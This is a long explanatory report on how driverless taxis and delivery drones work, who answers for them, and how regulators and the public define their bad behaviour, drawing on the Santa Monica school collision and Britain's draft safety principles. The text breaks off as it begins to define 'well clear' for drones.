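# Defining and preventing bad behaviour by driverless taxis and small uncrewed aircraft

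## How driverless taxis and small uncrewed aircraft work, and who answers for them

A driverless taxi is a passenger vehicle for hire that software drives, with no human driver on board. A small uncrewed aircraft, or drone, weighs roughly 25 kg (55 lb) or less, and a person on the ground or its own software controls it. Driverless taxis carry passengers on public streets in the United States, China, the Gulf and, in small numbers, Europe. Drones deliver meals and medicines to homes and inspect bridges, roofs and power lines. Because no driver or pilot is on board to make each small decision, people have to decide in advance how the machine should behave, and somebody has to answer for it when it behaves badly.

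### Sensing, predicting, planning, acting

Driverless taxis and drones both run a four-step loop many times a second. Suppose a taxi is driving down a two-way street where a van is double-parked and a cyclist is riding between the taxi and the van.

- **Sensing.** Cameras, radar and, on most vehicles, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw readings. Software turns these into a list of objects with positions and speeds: a stationary van, a moving cyclist, an oncoming car.
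- **Predicting.** The software estimates where each object may be over the next few seconds. The cyclist will probably swing out around the van. The van's door might open.
- **Planning.** The software compares possible paths, such as overtaking the cyclist before the van or hanging back until the cyclist is through, and picks one.
- **Acting.** Control software converts the chosen path into steering and braking.

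Then the loop starts again with new readings. If one pass takes a tenth of a second, a car at 50 km/h moves about 1.4 metres during it.

A drone delivering dinner to a back garden meets less traffic than a driverless taxi, but its last few metres are harder. Before take-off, planning software chooses a route that avoids tall obstacles and other flights it has on record. On the way, the drone finds its position by satellite, corrects for wind, and may receive the radio signals that many crewed aircraft use to broadcast their position. Over the garden, its software uses a downward-facing camera to look for a patch clear of obstacles such as washing lines and dogs. If it finds one, the drone hovers and lowers the bag on a line. If a dog keeps running underneath, the drone waits, and after a set time it flies home with the food.

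Engineers write some of this software by hand and train the rest on data. Every modern system uses trained software to recognise a cyclist in a camera image, and predicting what the cyclist will do is mostly learned too. Engineers usually hand-write the equations that keep a car in its lane or a drone level in a gust, along with fixed limits such as a top speed or a forbidden zone. Companies differ in how they handle planning. Some let a trained network propose a path and then check it against written rules, while Tesla trains one large network to turn camera images into driving commands. Drones generally rely more on hand-written control equations and use learned image recognition mainly at the delivery point.

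A network can learn to drive by imitating recordings of human driving, or by trial and error in simulation, which engineers call reinforcement learning. The Chinese developer Pony.ai uses both. Pony AI's stock-exchange filing *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) describes a first stage that builds basic driving skill and a reinforcement stage meant to carry the software past the limits of human driving data and deal with rare hazards. Learned models now also generate some of the simulations. Baidu, whose Apollo Go service is China's largest driverless taxi operator, launched a model in November 2026 that generates up to 100,000 km of simulated driving a day, including artificial camera and lidar readings, as ChinaTechNews.com staff reported in *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026).

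Reinforcement learning trains software using a score that the developer has to write. If the score penalises collisions heavily and close passes hardly at all, the software can learn to pass cyclists closely. The score therefore includes a judgement about bad behaviour, whether or not anyone has stated it openly. That judgement is hard to find after training, because nobody can read millions of learned numbers the way an engineer can read a written rule and work out what it will do. Engineers therefore learn most of what they know about a trained system by watching it drive.

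### Level 4, operating limits and the safe stop

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that does all the driving while it is switched on. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, a human must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the human may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 system does all the driving and handles its own failures without expecting anyone to take over, but only under stated conditions. A Level 5 system would do the same without those conditions. A driverless taxi is a Level 4 vehicle. The level describes how the developer has divided the work between person and machine, not how safely the system drives.

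Those conditions are the vehicle's operating limits, which engineers call its "operational design domain". They cover the places, weather, speeds and other circumstances the vehicle is designed for. These limits can shrink as well as grow. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American service, took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 and began putting them back at the end of July (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). A regulator may also permit less than the design allows, so a taxi is often allowed to carry passengers in a smaller area than it could handle.

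When the ADS encounters a situation it can't handle, such as a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road, it can request remote assistance. A person elsewhere looks through the car's cameras and answers a question or suggests a path, while the ADS keeps driving. In remote driving, the distant person steers the car, which depends far more on a fast and reliable connection.

California's regulator collects data on how often driverless taxis need remote help. Hubbard reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops by Waymo cars in the state in the third quarter of 2026, about four per hundred rides, or roughly one every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. A high count is hard to interpret without knowing what help the cars requested, since a car that readily requests help may be safer than one that proceeds when uncertain.

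If help doesn't come, a sensor fails or the car is outside its operating limits, the ADS has to bring the car to a safe stop, known technically as a "minimal risk condition". It may pull into a side street, stop at the kerb or, at worst, halt in the lane. How safe the stop is depends on where the car ends up. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, recounts that some 80 to 100 Apollo Go cars lost their link to Baidu's cloud on 31 March 2026 and halted where they were on main roads in Wuhan, and that following drivers ran into some of them. A draft mandatory Chinese standard, completed that June, would require the on-board system to handle a lost connection itself instead of leaving it to remote staff.

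### Flight out of sight, and its fallbacks

Aviation rules start from the assumption that a person can see the aircraft and keep it away from others, such as helicopters. Most delivery flights, and many inspections of long structures, take place beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where nobody on the ground can see the aircraft unaided. These flights need detect and avoid, the sensing and manoeuvring by which an uncrewed aircraft keeps clear of others.

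A remote pilot is the person responsible for a flight from the ground. For a roof inspection, that person may fly the aircraft by hand. At a delivery company, software usually flies the whole route, while one person watches many aircraft on a screen and can recall, hold or land any of them. "Supervisor" describes that job better than "pilot". The US Federal Aviation Administration moved towards that term in its 2025 proposal for routine flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), which gives the responsible role to an "operations supervisor".

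An aircraft has no equivalent of the kerb. It has three ordinary fallbacks instead, each with its own cost.

*Returning* to the launch site suits a lost radio link or a blocked delivery point, but the drone needs enough battery for the whole trip back, perhaps against the wind. *Hovering* gives a supervisor time to decide or another aircraft time to pass, but it uses a lot of energy and leaves the drone in the airspace where the problem arose. *Landing* ends the flight soonest and is often the only choice when a motor or battery is failing, though the ground below may be a road or a playground. Operators therefore choose emergency landing places in advance.

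Because a drone carries nobody, its operator can let it crash into an empty field to protect people elsewhere, which is not an option for a taxi with passengers. But a stopped taxi needs no more road and endangers nobody above or below it, while a drone keeps using its battery until it is on the ground.

### The parties and what each controls

No single party controls all of a vehicle's conduct.

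| Party | Driverless taxi | Small uncrewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer or developer | Builds the car and the ADS (often two firms); sets operating limits; writes software updates | Builds the aircraft and flight software; sets limits for wind, rain and load |
| Operator | Chooses streets and hours; maintains the cars; can halt the service | Chooses routes and launch sites; trains staff; can ground the fleet |
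| Remote staff | Answer the ADS's requests; speak to passengers and police | Supervise flights; order a return, hold or landing |
| Vehicle regulator | Sets vehicle safety rules; can require a recall (a formal correction of a defect, usually a software update) | Usually no role |
| Aviation regulator | No role | Sets rules for aircraft, operators, staff and airspace |
| City | Manages streets, kerbs and emergency scenes; power over permits varies | Controls some land use, including launch sites; little say over airspace |
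| Other users | Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, who react to the car and report its faults | Crewed aircraft that share the sky; people below, who bear noise and risk |

Authority is more divided among regulators on the road than in the air. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a federal agency, oversees the vehicle, while the states decide who may drive on their roads and who may sell rides. California divides that work between its motor vehicle department and its Public Utilities Commission, and leaves cities with little formal power over permits. Chinese city governments have much more power because they decide which districts to open to driverless taxis. In American airspace, the Federal Aviation Administration holds nearly all the authority.

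Companies also divide the work in different ways. Tesla builds the car and the ADS and runs the service. Waymo fits its own ADS to cars that other companies make. According to ChinaTechNews.com, Chinese developers have largely chosen to supply the technology and leave carmakers, ride-hailing platforms and local fleet operators to bear much of the cost of fleets abroad. A passenger may then book through one company, ride in a second company's vehicle running a third company's software, and depend on a fourth to clean the sensors. If the car runs a red light, there is no driver to fine, so the law has to specify which company is responsible instead. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a separate licence for operators of journeys with no responsible person on board.

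### How many there are

Waymo was operating in 15 American cities at the end of October 2026, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. It then had roughly 4,000 cars and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. Those two numbers are less certain than the others because Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, took them from a Semafor report that relied on unnamed people familiar with the plans. Waymo's nationwide figure of more than 400,000 rides a week dates from February and is surely too low by now, since Hubbard puts California alone at about 357,000 a week in September.

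Tesla had 1,507 driverless cars registered in Texas on 17 November 2026 and Waymo had 1,321, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a Chinese news item on the state's records. But registered cars aren't necessarily carrying passengers, and Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, found that Waymo was driving about seven times as many miles a week as Tesla across the country. On 2 December, Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles, compared with more than 200 million for Waymo. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla's total may include miles with a human supervisor. Just over half of Tesla's Texas cars are Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals, so a person on board has no ordinary means of taking over.

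China's Apollo Go covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter of 2026 and had a presence in 30 cities by October, as 杨 (2026) reported in *百度Q3财报*. That distance is well short of the 33.3 million miles that Waymo drove in California alone. The 30 cities include places such as London where the company is still testing. In Wuhan, its cars reportedly resumed service in three districts in August after a halt of about four months, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

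Pony.ai had 2,768 driverless taxis on 30 September and aimed for 3,500 by the end of the year. Its rival WeRide had more than 2,300 a month later. Both are growing abroad. According to 红星资本局's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026), WeRide earned over 90% of its third-quarter taxi revenue outside China and had about 600 vehicles in the Middle East. Europe is at an earlier stage. In September Pony.ai began carrying invited passengers in Zagreb with no driver on board, which it describes as a European first.

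Drone companies tend to publish their total deliveries, which are hard to compare with miles or fleet sizes. Wing, another Alphabet company, had completed more than a million home deliveries by July 2026, according to Pichai (2026) in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Its partners include Walmart and DoorDash. Zipline, which began by flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda, announced its millionth delivery in 2024. Amazon in the United States and Meituan in China also deliver by drone.

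### The order of the work

Keeping these fleets' conduct acceptable involves seven tasks, which the example of the cyclist beside the double-parked van illustrates. Someone has to **define** what counts as bad behaviour, such as passing a cyclist too closely. Engineers then **specify** it precisely enough for a computer to check, by choosing a distance, a speed range and any exceptions. They **test** the vehicle against the specification in simulation, on closed tracks and on the road. A regulator reviews the evidence and decides whether to **permit** the service. Once the cars are running, the operator and the authorities **monitor** them for close passes as well as crashes. If a car that passed its tests still drives too close to a cyclist, investigators **diagnose** the cause, which may lie in the sensors, the training, the specification or the original definition. The company then has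 to **correct** the fault, voluntarily or under compulsion, with new software, tighter operating limits or a halt to the service, and test the vehicle again before it returns to service.

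## Deciding what counts as bad behaviour by a driverless taxi

A usable definition of bad behaviour has to describe the taxi's conduct, including but not limited to causing injury. Crashes are a likely starting point because police forces, insurers and regulators already count them, but a crash count includes crashes that were not the taxi's fault, such as when another driver runs into the back of a taxi waiting properly at a red light. It also misses dangerous conduct that hasn't led to a crash. A taxi that speeds past a school every morning may go for years without hitting anyone.

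### A working list

Eight kinds of bad behaviour cover most of the complaints about driverless taxis. A single act can belong to more than one.

- **Causing injury.** A Waymo car in San Francisco stopped in a cycle lane and a passenger opened the rear door into a cyclist, Jenifer Hanki, who then hit a second Waymo car blocking the same lane. Hanki sued, alleging that the system meant to warn passengers of such hazards had failed, as the cycling news site road.cc reported.
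- **Creating danger without a collision.** A car overtakes a cyclist with half a metre to spare. Nobody is hurt and no crash record exists, but a pothole would have been enough to cause one.
- **Breaking traffic law.** The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is reviewing a petition which alleges that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The notice from NHTSA (2026) lists no crashes. In November the agency also opened a query into 2,895 Waymo cars over school bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).
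- **Blocking traffic or emergency crews.** The Apollo Go cars that halted on Wuhan's main roads in March 2026 obstructed traffic on a large scale. One car stopped across the exit of a fire station could do more harm than all of them.
- **Moving unpredictably.** A car brakes hard for a bird, and the driver behind has no reason to expect it.
- **Being too timid.** A car waits at a roundabout for a far larger gap than it needs, until impatient drivers start to swing round it.
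- **Leaving the operating limits.** A car designed for light rain carries on into thick fog. Closed roads are a related case: Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 after reports that some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, as described by Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*.
- **Shifting risk onto one group of road users.** A car pulls into a cycle lane so that its passenger can get out at the right door. The passenger saves a short walk, and each approaching cyclist has to move out into traffic.

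Cities tend to care about problems that crash statistics miss. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) has separate headings for congestion, accessibility, dealings with the emergency services and road danger in its criteria for consenting to a service. NACTO, an association of city transport officials in the United States, made a similar request of the federal government in *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), which also covers the needs of first responders.

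Some of the entries also conflict. A developer can reduce close passes by making the car hang back, but at some point the car becomes timid. Deciding how far to go requires a standard of good driving as well as the list, and a collision in California shows how much the answer depends on which standard is used.

### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody on board struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The most detailed account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary notice from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes and recommends changes but does not regulate vehicles.

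The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left into 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph (27 km/h). Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The car braked, struck her near its front right headlight and stopped almost at once. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistance worker in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to pull over.

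The car was within the 25 mph limit at that spot, although a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier.

Waymo presented the collision as evidence that its system works. It reported in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so a car at 14 mph carries more than five times as much energy as the same car at 6 mph.

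Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, objected to the comparison. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman argued that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another route, and so would not have needed a panic stop. Koopman pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, wanted Waymo to publish the video, including what the girl was doing before she came into view.

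Simple arithmetic supports Koopman's point. When a car brakes with constant force over a fixed distance, the square of its starting speed minus the square of its final speed is always the same. For the Waymo car, with speeds in mph, that difference is at least 17² − 6², or 253. A car that started at 15 mph has a squared speed of only 225, so it would have stopped before reaching the girl. She had also come from the car's left and met its right headlight, so she was nearly clear. The extra 2 mph may therefore have mattered as much as the car's quick reaction, although the calculation is only an illustration because it assumes the same braking and the same distance when she appeared.

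Waymo's comparison and Koopman's objection can therefore both be right. The company measured how well the car dealt with an emergency, and Koopman was asking whether a good driver would have been in one. Waymo's modelled human appears to start from the car's own speed, so the comparison can't reveal whether that speed was sensible. (How engineers turn a careful driver into a computable model belongs with the writing of rules.)

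The regulator is asking Koopman's question too. NHTSA's (2026) notice opening the investigation records that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the young pedestrians nearby. It will look at how Waymo intends its software to behave in and around school zones, especially at drop-off and pick-up times, including whether it keeps to the posted speed limit. It will also look at what the car did after the impact.

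This was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reported that critics called for the service to be suspended. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026.

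### Three ways to use a human driver as the standard

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission had already examined the choice that divides Waymo and Koopman. In a four-year review of the law on automated vehicles, they considered three standards. The wording in the table comes from the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the British government's consultation on safety principles. The other two columns apply each standard to Santa Monica and give its main weakness.

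| Standard | What it would ask about Santa Monica | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as a competent and careful human driver | Would such a driver have passed that queue more slowly? | People disagree about what the words mean and how many drivers qualify |
| As safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident | Would anyone have blamed a human driver in the car's place? | Ignores conduct that causes no accident, such as a close pass or a blocked ambulance |
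| Overall, safer than the average human driver | Nothing, since a single collision cannot answer it | The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and a good total can hide extra harm to one group |

Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about what the standard should be. In their joint report of January 2022, the Commissions recommended that the law require the transport secretary to publish a standard, rather than choosing one themselves. The government of the day proposed "competent and careful", which 56% of respondents to that proposal supported and 39% opposed.

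The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets two tests. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use must make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. The first test can be applied to one car on one street. The second, like the Commissions' "safer than average" option, can be judged only from the record of a whole fleet. A United Nations regulation on automated driving also uses the competent and careful driver as its minimum standard. The Department expected that regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

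The careful and competent driver is the most useful of the three standards for judging conduct, because it is the only one that covers decisions made before anything goes wrong, such as how fast to pass a line of cars outside a school at half past eight. Its vagueness is a drawback, which the British government has tried to reduce by describing what such a driver does.

### Britain's ten draft principles

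On 17 June 2026 the Department for Transport published a draft "statement of safety principles". The transport secretary must pay particular regard to the final version when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely enough to be authorised. In shortened form, a self-driving vehicle should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code (Britain's official guide for road users), including temporary restrictions such as roadworks;
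2. stay under control at all times, even during unexpected events;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably and signal its intentions clearly;
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision;
8. interact safely with the emergency services and respond to their instructions;
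9. drive itself only within its design limits;
10. suit the territory where it operates.

Under the tenth principle, when a developer uses data from human drivers to show that a vehicle is safe, the data should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. So a company could not defend a close pass by showing that most local drivers pass just as closely.

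The draft covers most of the working list. The sixth principle deals with shifting risk, which few safety standards mention, and the third describes the kind of anticipation that Koopman found missing in Santa Monica. However, no principle specifically addresses excessive caution or holding up ordinary traffic. A car that sat at a roundabout for two minutes might violate the fifth principle, on predictability, but someone would have to make that case.

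Some respondents wanted a number instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department refused for several reasons. British fleets will be too small for some time to produce statistically meaningful results. Human crash rates vary by road type, and gaps in some police forces' records make local comparisons unreliable. Collision figures are also only available after the event, so the transport secretary would not have them on the day of the decision.

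Great Britain had 1,624 road deaths in 2023 over roughly 330 billion vehicle miles, or about one death for every 200 million miles. A pilot fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would take about 55 years to drive 200 million miles. Less serious collisions are more common, so counting them would show sooner how safe the fleet is, but police records of them are less complete.

Another, more positive reason for the Department was that examiners can test behaviour. Britain's driving test agency has worked with the vehicle approval authority to adapt driving examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch approval authority is considering something similar for automated lane-keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the national training programme for driving examiners.

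All of this depends on the Department's stated assumption that road safety will improve overall if vehicles behave as careful and competent drivers do. That is plausible but unproven. An examiner can confirm that a car slows for a hidden child and obeys a school-zone limit without learning what it does 12 metres past the end of the zone, when car doors are opening on the other side of the street. The government plans to check the results each year once fleets are running, and measured crash rates will matter then.

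The Trump administration is also developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

### What supporters and critics said

Most of the published argument about the British standard predates the draft. The government asked for evidence between June and September 2025 and received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. Its summary, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), shows replies from several safety and road user groups, research and consultancy bodies, insurers, trade bodies and developers. No organisation replied as an academic body or a disability group, which is a notable gap for a standard meant to protect everyone.

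Critics of the "careful and competent" standard thought it too low. Some argued that it implied accepting the present number of deaths. Others pointed out that a machine with sensors facing in every direction, which does not get tired, ought to do better than a person. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents took this view in *Automated vehicles* (2025), calling the careful human driver "a floor, not a ceiling". In *Driverless taxis in London must be bike safe*, Cycling UK also asked whether a "competent" driver was too low a bar, and how anyone would measure competence.

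Supporters of the standard replied that it is already higher than average driving, and that a stricter one would delay vehicles that could save lives. Developers added that nobody has defined, or can measure, a standard higher than "careful and competent". The Department largely agreed with them. It noticed that people who described a "higher" standard mostly listed behaviours the existing one already covers, such as spotting hazards earlier, obeying the rules and being considerate.

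That observation weakens the case for a higher standard of *behaviour*, but not RoSPA's argument about *performance*. Two drivers can both watch for children between parked cars, and one may still spot more of them. The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" that of careful and competent drivers, although the Act would have allowed "higher than".

Respondents disagreed much less about fairness. Of the 59 who answered the question, 85% wanted a principle on equality between road users. Many respondents in 2025 argued that an improvement on average would not be good enough if some road users, such as cyclists, ended up worse off. These responses led to the sixth and seventh draft principles.

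*Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), by the transport technology trade body ITS UK, is one of the few published reactions to the draft itself. ITS UK supports the ten principles as a sensible foundation but wants them accompanied by clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. A developer would have good reason to want the same, since they can't test whether a car is "considerate around pedestrians" until someone decides what a considerate car does.

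The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, the date given in *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The government does not appear to have published a response by early December, so the ten principles remain a draft.

### What the public counts as good and bad driving

Open survey questions reveal more about what people would count as bad driving by a driverless car than asking whether they would ride in one, as surveys often do. *Public anticipations of self-driving vehicles in the UK and US* analyses what 4,860 British and 1,890 American respondents wrote about what self-driving vehicles brought to mind and why companies should or should not develop them. Safety dominated the answers, and worries about it were more common than hopes. Many respondents also expressed views that developers might not share about the relationship between these vehicles and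 other road users.

The best British evidence for detail about conduct comes from six workshops described in the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). The consultancies DG Cities and Reed Mobility ran one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers in each of three places. They chose Leicester as a city, Stirling as a smaller town with suburbs, and Acle and its surrounding villages in Norfolk as a rural area. The 84 participants questioned experts, sorted cards describing traffic scenarios, discussed what kinds of evidence they would trust, and filled in a survey before and after the workshops.

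Participants described good driving in terms of behaviour, and hardly ever in terms of statistics. Drivers and non-drivers both wanted a driver who obeys the rules, anticipates what others will do and shows consideration. Some drivers in Leicester suggested adding "considerate" to the "careful and competent" standard. Non-drivers put more weight on attention and a calm temper. Rural participants mentioned horses, farm machinery and reversing on single-track lanes, while people in Leicester talked more about reading pedestrians' body language.

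Most of the drivers thought the majority of British motorists were careful and competent. None of the non-drivers in Leicester agreed, and some said they felt unsafe in their own area. People who spend their time outside cars may therefore set a higher standard for a driverless taxi than its programmers do, since most programmers presumably drive.

Participants disagreed about how cautious automated cars should be. Rural drivers did not want the cars to be so cautious that they frustrated everyone behind, and rural non-drivers complained that the cars would overreact to hazards like birds. Non-drivers in Stirling expected automated cars to be unpredictable, so they wanted them to drive more slowly than people do, but they also wanted them to enter roundabouts without hesitating.

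Before the workshops, 37.9% of participants thought that "careful and competent" was a reasonable way to judge automated vehicles. Afterwards 72.6% did, and the share who were unsure fell from 44.8% to 16.7%. However, the organisers had shown participants a graph that placed the careful and competent driver well above the average one, and people accepted the standard once they understood it that way. Without that guidance, one participant thought that half of all drivers would qualify, and another wanted something better than the top 5%. The researchers also warn that the 84 volunteers do not represent the country.

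Participants judging the road incidents on the cards often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. This is close to Koopman's view of the Santa Monica case, and it suggests that a company won't persuade many people by showing that its car hit someone more gently than a human would have. Participants also wouldn't simply trust the company's own claims. When asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose real-world injury and collision data.

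### When good drivers break the rules

A cyclist is riding at 8 mph on a road with a solid line down the middle. A human driver waits for a clear view, crosses the line and gives the cyclist plenty of room. A driverless taxi that won't cross the line must either squeeze past inside the lane or crawl behind for a mile while a queue builds up.

Participants in the Norfolk workshops disagreed about when an automated car should depart from the rules of the road. Rural drivers expected it to cross road markings where a safe manoeuvre required it, and some thought that rigid obedience would provoke other drivers into driving dangerously. Rural non-drivers wanted the car to follow the Highway Code without deviation, or to depart from it only to avoid an accident.

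The full text of the rule settles part of the dispute. The Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid white line, if the road is clear, to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less. If the car in the example had the complete rule, it would not need permission to break it. Other cases are harder. The law may contain no exception for a driver who edges over the stop line at a red light to let an ambulance through, even though most people would want the driver to move.

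The argument for flexibility fails for cycle lanes. Christopher White, who heads the San Francisco Bicycle Coalition, told reporters that Waymo cars pull into cycle lanes all the time to pick up and drop off passengers, and that the companies call this normal practice because customers expect it. Waymo denied this, telling road.cc that its cars take the safest action available and often circle the block to find a better place. Nobody outside the company has published a count to settle the matter. But if White is right, customers' expectations are a poor excuse. A human taxi driver may well do the same, and Hanki's lawsuit describes the harm that can result.

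The two examples differ in who benefits and who bears the risk. Crossing the line gives the cyclist more room, and the car does it only when no one is coming the other way. Stopping in the cycle lane saves the passenger a short walk but puts the cyclist at risk. "Good drivers do it" is a reasonable defence of crossing the line but not of stopping in the cycle lane, because many otherwise good drivers park inconsiderately.

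There is also reason to be stricter with software than with people, because every car in a fleet can repeat the same bad habit, while a human driver's bad habit affects only that driver's journeys. If one in a hundred of Waymo's California rides ended with the car blocking a cycle lane, that would happen more than 3,500 times a week at September's rate of rides. Some of those who responded to the British government in 2025 similarly said that automated vehicles vary less than human drivers, so they may be consistently wrong.

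The British draft leans towards strictness. Its first principle requires vehicles to follow the law and the Highway Code, without listing any exceptions, and its tenth rules out comparisons with drivers who ignore the rules. The draft also requires vehicles to minimise harm, but doesn't specify whether this or following the rules takes priority when the two conflict. A sensible policy would list each permitted departure from the rules in advance, limit it to cases where it reduces danger to the people exposed, and make the list available to a regulator. If the choice were left to a network trained on human driving, the network would learn the cycle-lane habit along with the good ones.

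### How much the unavoidable crash matters

For years the best-known ethical question about driverless cars was whom they should kill when a death was unavoidable. For example, a car whose brakes have failed might have to either hit a group of pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passengers. The Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, collected about 40 million answers to such dilemmas from people in 233 countries and territories. Respondents generally preferred to save more lives over fewer and the young over the old, though preferences differed markedly between cultures.

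Such puzzles leave out most of what makes driving difficult. The respondent knows for certain who will die on each path, whereas a real car can only estimate whether an object is a pedestrian, whether the road is dry and whether a swerve will work. In most emergencies, braking hard in a straight line is both the simplest response and the one least likely to create a new victim. The puzzles also begin after the important decisions have been made. In Santa Monica, the dispute is about the car's speed a few seconds before the collision, and nobody has suggested that it should have hit someone else.

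The dilemmas still have some value, because software will do something when a crash is unavoidable, whether or not anyone thought about it beforehand. Drivers in the Leicester workshop also listed moral decisions among the things an automated car must manage. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving gave a workable answer that developers can adopt without ranking one person's life against another's. It prohibited any choice between victims by age, sex or other personal features, accepted that software might aim to reduce the number of injuries, and put the main effort into preventing such situations from arising.

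The everyday moral question for a driverless taxi is how to divide small risks between people. When it overtakes a cyclist, leaving an extra 20 centimetres of room moves the car 20 centimetres closer to oncoming traffic. When it passes a school, driving more slowly delays the passenger by a few seconds but reduces the risk to children. None of these choices looks like a dilemma on its own, and very few end in a crash. But a fleet makes them many thousands of times a day, and the engineers who set the distances and speeds decide who bears the risk.

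## Deciding what counts as bad behaviour by a small uncrewed aircraft

The list of bad behaviour for driverless taxis fits drones badly. A drone in trouble can't just stop, as a taxi usually can, and it puts different people at risk. A cyclist next to a taxi is in traffic and can watch it, but someone reading in a garden under a delivery route hasn't chosen to be in traffic and probably won't look up. The worst outcome is a collision with a crewed aircraft, which could kill everyone on board and people on the ground. Much of the definition of bad behaviour for drones therefore concerns how far apart aircraft stay and which of them gives way.

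### A list for the air

- Falling on people or property. Two Amazon delivery drones, each weighing over 50 lb (23 kg), hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other in autumn 2025. Debris fell into two parking lots but hurt nobody, according to AOPA (2025), the main association of American private pilots. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed rules that would allow routine flights over people but not over concerts, sporting events or crowded parks, as FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* explains.
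- Flying away. The drone stops responding to its supervisor and keeps going, perhaps until its battery runs out. Nobody can choose where it comes down.
- Leaving the approved area or height. The same proposal would keep most drones below 400 ft (120 m). A drone that strays up to 700 ft may meet nothing, but light aircraft and helicopters routinely fly there.
- Failing to give way. A drone holds its course towards a crop-spraying plane, and the plane's pilot has to swerve.
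- Landing or dropping a load in the wrong place. A dinner on the neighbour's roof is a nuisance. The same bag on a busy road is a hazard, and a parcel of medicine in the wrong garden may be one too if a child finds it first.
- Obstructing emergency aircraft. In January 2025 a hobbyist's drone struck a water-carrying plane that was fighting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, and made a hole in its wing. Even a drone that hits nothing can keep firefighting aircraft on the ground while crews wait for it to leave.
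- Causing noise or filming people. A drone can do either while working exactly as its designers intended, so people disagree about whether it is misbehaving at all.

As on the road, avoiding one kind of bad behaviour can cause another. A drone that dodges a helicopter leaves its approved route and may end up in the path of another drone or close to a building. It is fairly clear that avoiding the helicopter should take priority here, because the helicopter has people in it.

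### Turning "well clear" into a distance

Under American law, a pilot who must give way to another aircraft may not pass over, under or ahead of it unless "well clear". Pilots have always judged this by eye, but software needs a numerical definition of the term.

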